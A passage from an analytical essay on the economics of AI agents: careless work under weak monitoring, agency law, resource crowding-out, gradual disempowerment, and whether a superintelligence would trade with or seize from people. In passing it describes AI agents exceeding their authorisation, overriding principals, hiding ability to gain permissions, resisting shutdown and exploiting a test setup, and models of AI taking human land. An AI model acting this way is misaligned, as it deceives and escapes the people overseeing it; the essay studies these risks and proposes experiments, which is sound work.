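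Newer work doesn't necessarily fill the gap. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal and an agent with different beliefs about how the world works, but there only the principal knows the truth.

The standard models miss the loss an employer can suffer when she misjudges what the system can do, as the report example shows. Suppose the analyst believes that a careless report succeeds half the time, and offers the $250 bonus on that basis. If the system can in fact make a careless report look successful 80% of the time, it will choose to be careless, because it makes $200 on average that way and only $125 by being careful. If a good report is worth $1,000 to her and a careless one is worth nothing, she expects to gain $675 on average but instead loses $200. She loses money because she chose the wrong contract, and she could not have foreseen this from the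 size of the rent in her original calculation.

Economists could model such mistakes, and a few have studied principals who don't know everything an agent can do. Economists told Carlier and Davidson that the conclusions of these models follow almost directly from the assumptions. In these models, if the principal overlooks a harmful action, the agent takes it. Hanson objected that supply and demand is also a simple model and still useful. But the dispute here is over how often principals would overlook something serious, and a model that assumes they do can't show how often it would happen.

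Hanson is right that high intelligence alone doesn't imply large losses but, as Christiano points out, models in which principals never misjudge their agents can't show that misjudgements would be harmless. The literature therefore doesn't justify confidence on either side.

### Agency law and AI agents

The law has dealt with disloyal agents for centuries, but it may not fit AI systems. Under the American rules that Kolt discusses, an agent must be a person, an organisation, a government or some other entity that can hold rights and owe duties, so a system that can do neither is legally closer to a tool.

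A principal who catches a human agent cheating can dismiss her, seek legal penalties or damage her reputation. Kolt finds problems with each of these measures against AI agents. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, or difficult if the agent can resist. Fines and prison don't deter a system that values neither money nor freedom, and a bad reputation may not matter to it either.

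Developers could try to make systems care about such things. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that a program built to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. A system that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist being switched off. This complicates the earlier result about fines, because a contractor with savings needs no rent to work carefully but may want to protect and increase those savings. As long as systems remain tools, it seems wiser not to give them such interests merely to make fines work.

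Kolt also asks who is responsible when agents hire other agents. Agents may generally appoint subagents only if they reasonably believe that the principal agrees, or in an emergency when they can't reach her. A fast system could create hundreds of copies before its principal has read the first message, so she would have to set limits in advance.

Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful about the economic side. They argue that engineers who build teams of AI agents should use tools economists developed for people, such as screening, audits and reputation scores. A system that behaves well in tests to gain trust it will later abuse resembles a dealer who hides a fault in a used car. A system that secretly works against its instructions once in use resembles an employee who shirks, and economists already study both problems.

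The comparison helps identify where an agent could hide something, and it also applies when one AI system supervises others. But screening and reputation work on a used-car dealer because he wants to sell more cars. The remedies Rauba and colleagues suggest are less suited to a system that its principal has no way to reward, and they note that it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be.

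AI systems have one advantage over human agents here. Kolt notes that developers can make them keep detailed records of what they do and can run experiments on them that nobody could run on an employee.

### What current agents do

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that some of their AI agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Developers are nevertheless delegating more work to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

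These reports show that companies can own AI agents without being sure the agents will obey, and that they find the agents useful enough to keep delegating to them. The reports provide little evidence about AI contractors, because these agents couldn't choose another employer or keep what they earned.

In a comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Steve Phelps and a co-author described their 2023 experiment, in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's wishes in a simple online shopping task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which language models played both employer and worker. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and they behaved more as economic theory predicts when they deliberated longer. This is mild evidence that contract theory can describe such systems, though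 language models were also trained on a great deal of economics writing and may be imitating it.

### What would settle the point

Economists could start with models in which the principal is much less capable than the agent and can be wrong about what the agent can do. They could then widen the gap in ability while holding everything else fixed, and work out whether the principal's losses grow faster or more slowly than her gains.

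Experiments could measure the two probabilities in the rent formula. Researchers would give the same tasks to several generations of AI systems, telling some copies to work carefully and others to do the least work the client would accept. The clients could be people without training in the subject, or much older AI models, and the researchers would need to know the right answers. If clients found it harder to tell careful from careless work with each new generation, and the effort required for careful work didn't fall just as fast, the results would support Christiano's worry. If clients could still tell the difference, perhaps with help from other AI systems, Hanson's view would be more plausible.

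A second experiment could test whether an agent would leave a slow human client for a better offer. Researchers would wait until the agent was halfway through the client's job, then offer it more compute or a bigger budget to work for a fast system instead. They could vary the size of the offer and how long the agent has to wait for the human. An agent that finished the job whatever the offer would be behaving like a tool, while one that left when the offer got large enough would be behaving like a contractor. If it left, researchers could estimate how large an offer it took.

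It would also help to know whether more capable systems tend to be more or less faithful to their instructions. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, systems can understate their ability but not overstate it. If the more capable systems are also more faithful, tests of ability let the designer do as well as if she knew everything about each system. If they are less faithful, they will hide their ability to get the permissions meant for weaker, more faithful systems, and the designer can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

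Bergemann and colleagues also show that a weak monitor can, in theory, get a much stronger agent to do exactly what people want, even if nobody knows the monitor's bias. The monitor does this by choosing among reward schemes that the designer wrote. The proof assumes that the agent responds to those rewards, and the obvious way to test this is to build such a monitor and try it on increasingly strong agents.

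## Whether AI systems that gather resources would crowd people out

An AI system that works faithfully for its owner still needs electricity, land and materials, as everyone else does. If such systems came to control most of these resources, people could lose access to them. The systems' owners might pay more than other people can afford, or the systems might take the resources if nobody could stop them.

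### How a system could come to command resources

An AI system could gather resources most easily without owning them. A company's directors may ask a system how much profit to reinvest, and follow its advice because rivals that follow such advice grow faster. If the company earns 20% a year and reinvests all of it, its capital grows 38-fold in twenty years. The shareholders own all of that capital on paper but have received no dividends. They can still demand a dividend or replace the directors. They lose control only if they no longer understand the business well enough to overrule the system.

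A system could also save part of its pay if it earned more than its work cost. The contractor in the previous section kept $125 for each report. At a hundred times human speed, one copy could write 100 reports in a forty-hour week and save $650,000 a year. If the client instead paid one bonus for every ten successful reports, the same copy would save only about $1,600.

To own those savings outright, a system would need *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Companies have it, but as of late 2026 no major legal system had given it to AI systems. Some American states have ruled it out. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists such laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for a similar bill in March 2026, and Tennessee has reportedly enacted one.

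As introduced, a bill in Ohio would go further and forbid AI systems to own property or hold a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Even this would block only the third route, because a company can own a power station and its human directors could still sign whatever an AI system recommends.

The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently. But a legislature can repeal a statute, and it might come under pressure to do so if businesses found it profitable to let AI systems own things.

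### Outbidding people within the law

People can lose resources to richer buyers without anyone breaking a rule. Smith gives two examples. Farms take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short of water. In India in the late nineteenth century, farmers grew crops for export on land that could have fed local people, and this is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

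AI could have a similar effect if it made some people much richer and also needed the same resources as everyone else. Suppose a person earns $50,000 a year and spends 5% of it on food, energy and housing. Her income grows by 5% a year, but the cost of these necessities grows by 10%.

| Year | Income | Cost of necessities | Share of income | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $2,500 | 5% | $47,500 |
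| 15 | $104,000 | $10,000 | 10% | $94,000 |
| 30 | $216,000 | $44,000 | 20% | $172,000 |
| 50 | $573,000 | $293,000 | 51% | $280,000 |
| 60 | $934,000 | $761,000 | 82% | $173,000 |
| 64 | $1,135,000 | $1,114,000 | 98% | $21,000 |

The share doubles about every 15 years and reaches all of her income after about 64 years. For the first 50 years she has more left over each year, so she would probably think things were going well. What she has left then falls to zero in about 14 years. A government that waited for living standards to fall would have little time to act.

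The example depends on necessities becoming more expensive for decades, which might happen if the supply of land is fixed and the number of machines keeps growing. Better technology could slow the rise, for instance by producing food with less land. The example also describes someone who has to buy everything she needs. If she owned a house, a field and some solar panels, higher prices wouldn't force her out, because she could refuse to sell. Rising prices are a greater threat to people who live on a cash payment than to people who own some of the scarce resource.

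### Reserving resources for people

Smith favours limits on AI's use of energy and land, though perhaps not as strict as the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates. Governments could also tax AI's owners. Smith expects most governments to act if lives were at stake, because societies seem not to let a few owners take everything while everyone else dies. His Indian example is a reason to doubt this, because India's colonial rulers were not accountable to the people who starved.

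Reserving some land for people could reduce output only slightly. In the version of Barnett's equation used earlier, land has an exponent of 0.1. If a government kept machines off a tenth of all land, output would be multiplied by 0.9^0.1, a loss of about 1%. Keeping them off half of it would reduce output by about 7%. The loss grows as land gets scarcer relative to everything else. With an exponent of 0.5, reserving a tenth of the land would reduce output by about 5%.

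A limit on data centres would also make compute scarcer and therefore more expensive. In Restrepo's model, that raises the highest wage an employer will pay for work that a machine could do. But more expensive compute would raise the price of everything that machines make, so people who don't work might lose more than they gained.

Deciding what counts as use by people would be harder. A data centre that designs medicines uses electricity that could have heated homes, but patients may value the medicines more. The government would also have to decide whether people could sell their share. The poorest might sell theirs in a bad year and have nothing to live on later, but banning sales would leave some of the reserve unused while its holders went without things they wanted more.

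One country also cannot reserve everything its people need. If it restricts data centres, companies can build them abroad and will still bid for copper, fuel and grain on world markets. As the reserved resources became more valuable, the owners of those data centres would also gain more from weakening the rules.

### What data centres use today

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or about 1.5% of all electricity used. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3%. These figures include data centres not used for AI.

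The effect on household bills depends on where people live. PJM, the grid operator for 13 American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and planned data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's auction. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people the grid serves, though businesses pay part of it.

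By contrast, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in US states where demand grew faster, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of their power lines over more sales. The two findings are compatible, since new customers can lower everyone's bills while a grid has spare capacity and raise them once capacity runs short.

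Data centres can already make electricity more expensive for households in some places, but nobody has shown that they are pricing people out of food or land. The agency's two figures imply growth of nearly 15% a year, though the 2030 figure is a projection. Estimates beyond 2030 are much less certain. If that growth continued, data centres would use as much electricity by about 2055 as the whole world used in 2024, but companies would presumably have built many more power stations by then. The worked example above assumes that supply can't keep up, which today's figures don't establish.

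### Whether institutions would keep serving people

A reserve lasts only while a government is willing to enforce it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments could lose that willingness even if no AI system plotted against anyone. States and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines fill these roles better, an institution that replaces people gains an advantage over one that doesn't.

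In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises how they expect AI systems to crowd people out. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in decisions. In culture, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI leaves citizens with little say. Each loss can make the others worse. For example, people without wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that doesn't depend on them has less reason to protect their other income.

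*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the tokens AI systems process, compares a government funded by taxes on AI to one funded by oil, which can pay its bills even if it neglects its citizens' work. The paper therefore recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about that work.

The comparison supports the worry about incentives, but oil money doesn't always lead governments to neglect their citizens. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still serves its citizens well. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive a large income from resources, but it doesn't show that they could survive the end of paid work.

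In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. People own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to people. If they do earn wages, competition between copies may push wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50%. The critic also thinks people would still shape culture through what they buy, even if machines made all of it.

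That leaves the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems were honest with them, they would foresee their own loss of power and could agree to prevent it. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

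This is a good objection to the claim that *nobody* would remain in charge. But it doesn't help the analyst much, because she is unlikely to be one of those few dozen people. She would depend on them, much as people who own nothing depend on charity.

Defenders of the original argument reply that honest advisers can't always solve problems caused by competition. Several states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because each state fears that a deal would weaken it later. Much of the disagreement depends on whether smarter advisers make such agreements easier or harder to reach, which is still an open question.

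The strength of the competition also matters. If looking after people reduced a country's growth from 20% a year to 19%, after fifty years its economy would be about a third smaller than that of a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 20%. That disadvantage is serious but perhaps bearable. If it reduced growth to 15%, the economy would be about an eighth of the rival's size.

Jedlička instead criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes things worse but leaving out feedback that slows the decline. For example, people organise, protest and vote when they expect to lose something. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology as an open door that people may decide not to go through. He thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI itself does.

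The state laws against AI personhood are an early example of such a reaction, since legislators passed them before any AI system could claim property. But these laws cost nobody much money. Resistance would be harder once whole industries relied on what voters wanted to stop, and people who no longer worked couldn't strike. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a conflict over the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not to expect ordinary people to win it.

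The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests how people might fail to react. Some might adopt beliefs that excuse what they already profit from, for example that nobody should care what happens in twenty years. They might then prefer AI systems that play down the danger. This is speculative, but it would explain how people could slowly lose control without anyone forcing them to accept it.

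### When taking pays better than trading

So far, the owners of AI systems have paid for what they use. A *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than any person, might not need to pay. Some people expect it to leave Earth alone anyway, because the rest of the solar system has plenty of energy and material.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do so. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune he attributes to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to.

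People might hope to trade their work for the sunlight. Yudkowsky answers with an example of comparative advantage. One country needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and a less productive country needs 50. If the first country trades 30 buns for 15 of the second's hot dogs, the first needs only 25 hours and the second only 45, so both gain.

But trade saves the stronger country only one hour. Now suppose that it could seize the weaker country's fields, and that the extra land would save it three hours. It would do better by seizing them, unless the fighting cost it more than two hours. In general, taking pays if

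value of the resource > gains from trade + cost of taking it

Comparative advantage shows that the gains from trade are above zero, but not that they exceed the value of the land or sunlight that the weaker side uses. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers often found Native Americans' land more profitable than trade with the people who lived on it.

Some superintelligences might be content with less, but Yudkowsky expects developers to replace an AI that doesn't try hard, because it makes less money. He also thinks that training systems to solve difficult problems teaches them to be persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was asked to break into software that had failed to start. The model found another fault in the test setup, used it to start a new copy of the software, and had that copy print the answer. This shows persistence on an assigned task, but it is weak evidence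 that a system would seek the whole output of the Sun.

The sunlight example is an easy case for people, because an AI system would have to give up only one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output to spare them. A system that cared about people even slightly would leave the gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. Yudkowsky agrees, but he doubts that developers know how to make a system care. While AI systems are still confined to Earth, people occupy a much larger share of the resources within reach. Sparing them would then mean giving up far more, although people would also be better able to defend themselves.

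### Thompson's four cases

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) is more hopeful in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and can buy or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

*Sanctions.* In the first case, a government can punish theft, perhaps by cutting off the system's electricity, so the system buys the zinc as long as the threat is credible. The threat is credible only if punishing the system costs people less than the theft. If the theft costs them $100, they will punish the system when doing so costs $60, but not when it costs $150, which would let the system steal safely.

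*Rival systems.* In the second case, the system is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to the territory of another system that takes less. The first system must now choose between taking everything once and taking a moderate amount every year. It chooses moderation if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

*S* is what the system gets in the year it takes everything, and *s* is what it gets each year after that, once people have left. *T* is what it gets each year if it takes a moderate amount. *δ* is how much a dollar next year is worth to it today, so a patient system has a *δ* close to 1. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 20, the system takes a moderate amount as long as *δ* is at least 0.75.

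*A single patient ruler.* In the third case, people can't leave. The same inequality holds, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. A patient ruler would tax them but leave them enough to make work worthwhile. It might also commit to fixed rules, since people invest more when they know what they can keep.

*Trade on credit.* In the last case, the system has only one chance to deal with people and no interest in their future, so it will take any surplus they produce. People therefore produce only what they need and offer to make more if the system pays in advance. Thompson adapts this case from an economic model of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. If the zinc is worth $100 to the system on delivery, and the system could earn $80 by ignoring people, it pays in advance as long as a dollar on delivery is worth at least 80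 cents to it now.

People are generally worse off in each case than in the one before. But Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the system is too impatient to take into account what they will produce later.

His standard for avoiding catastrophe is low. He acknowledges that a patient ruler might enslave people, and would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as these increased their output.

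Patience is also less certain than he suggests. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But if it can earn 50% a year on what it takes, a dollar next year is worth only 67 cents today, less than the 75 cents that moderation requires in the example. A faster-growing AI economy would therefore make theft more tempting, unless human output grew just as fast. Faster systems might also be less patient. If a system running at 1,000 times human speed cared 1% less about each further year of its own experience, it would give almost no weight to anything a calendar year away.

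The last case works for output that people haven't produced yet. It can't protect land, minerals or buildings, because these already exist, so people can't threaten not to produce them.

### What human output would have to be worth

Thompson assumes throughout that human output stays worth having. In a footnote he defends this with comparative advantage, much as Smith does.

We can use his inequality to see what happens if he is wrong. Suppose the system could earn 50 a year by removing people and using their land, but only 40 by taxing them. Now *s* is 50 instead of 20. The left side of the inequality can't exceed 50, and the right side is 60, so moderation is the worse choice for the system however patient it is. Patience makes things worse for people, because a patient system gives more weight to the years in which it would have their land.

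Thompson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about whether people would produce more for a superintelligence than it could produce itself with the resources those people use. A very rough calculation shows how uncertain the answer is. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would supply about 80 kilowatts on average, enough to run around 80 Nvidia H100 chips with their cooling. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, these chips would match eight human brains on the low estimate of the brain's computing power that Restrepo uses, and about a twelfth of a brain on the high one.

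The chips would also run all week, while a person works about a quarter of it. In a week, the chips powered from her cropland could do the work of more than thirty people on the low estimate, and about a third of a person on the high one. This comparison leaves out the cost of the chips and panels, which is large today. It also uses brain operations to measure useful work, which may overstate how much people do. As chips become cheaper and more efficient, the comparison will become less favorable to people.

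People might keep their land even if their work were worthless to the system, by making the land too costly to take. That cost is the last term in the first inequality. Thompson also considers a system that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but such a system might not want anything they could offer.

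### Property rights for AI systems

Guive Assadi proposes a protection that doesn't depend on human work. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company whose website published the forecast of collapsing wages by Barnett and his colleagues. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he argues that AI systems with stable, lasting aims should have the right to earn wages, sign contracts and own things such as land and shares. He doesn't think this makes sense for models like Claude Opus 4.5. In his view, systems that own property would want ownership to be secure, and would hesitate to rob people because that could endanger everyone's property.

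Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They have the votes to change the constitution and could win a war. But everyone else would then fear being next and have less reason to work or invest. After the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by about 40%.

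Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein also favour property rights for AI systems, but they expect the systems to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres. Assadi's version would work even if people only collected rent and dividends, so it avoids the weakest assumption in Thompson's model.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that property rights are useful because they encourage people to produce things. If humans produced nothing, AI systems could take their property and keep property rights for everyone who still did useful work. Assadi answers that systems that are useful now may later become obsolete. If the strongest systems robbed humans for being useless, the weaker ones would expect to be robbed next and object. Filan notes that this argument assumes new AI systems will keep making older ones obsolete. If owners could upgrade old systems indefinitely, those systems would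 have less to fear. Assadi replies that people might then be able to upgrade themselves too.

The settlers in Yudkowsky's example are some evidence against Assadi, because they took Native Americans' land while their own property remained fairly secure. They treated the people they robbed as outsiders, so few settlers feared being next. AI systems might treat humans the same way. Separating the two groups would be harder if AI systems and people owned shares in the same companies and borrowed from the same banks, because seizing human assets would then damage the AI systems' own.

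Another objection is that property rights would help AI systems gather resources. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, earn a 20% return each year and reinvest everything. People own the other 99%, earn the same return and spend half of that return. The systems' wealth grows by 20% a year and people's by 10%, so the systems legally own half of all wealth after about 53 years.

A 50% tax on the systems' income would reduce their growth to 10% and hold their share at 1%. This supports the critic's proposal to tax AI wages, but only while governments can collect the tax. The systems would have the money and the motive to lobby against it. Legal ownership could therefore reduce theft but make lawful crowding out more likely. A government would have to introduce the tax along with ownership rights, while AI systems still owned very little.

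Assadi also claims that a right to wages would encourage companies to build systems that share human aims. Presumably, a system with other aims would keep its pay to spend on those aims, making it less profitable to its developer. But companies earn more from systems that receive no wages, so they have little reason to support such a law.

### What would settle the point

The best early evidence on lawful crowding out would come from household budgets. Economists could compare rents, electricity bills and food prices over ten years or more in regions where companies build many data centres and similar regions where they build few. They would need separate figures for homeowners and tenants. If necessities took a growing share of tenants' income wherever data centres spread, even after utilities had time to build new power stations, the worked example would seem more realistic.

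Researchers could test whether owners still control their companies by recording how often directors reject an AI system's advice about investment, and what happens to those who do. Shareholders would still be in charge if they could regularly obtain a larger dividend against that advice. The most relevant measure for Kulveit and colleagues' argument is whether governments do less for citizens as taxes on work shrink as a share of revenue. Political scientists could follow the same countries over time rather than compare oil states with other states, which differ in too many ways.

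Researchers could test parts of the arguments about theft by placing AI agents in a simulated economy where they can trade with a weaker party or take its land. They could vary the value of the weaker party's output, the agents' returns on investment and the number of rivals. If Thompson's model is right, agents will take less when they have rivals or a long future, provided the output is worth more than the land. If Assadi's argument is right, agents who own property and expect to become obsolete themselves will protect the weaker party even when its output is worthless. Agents may behave differently in a simulation than when real resources are at stake, so a reassuring result would be weaker evidence than an alarming one.
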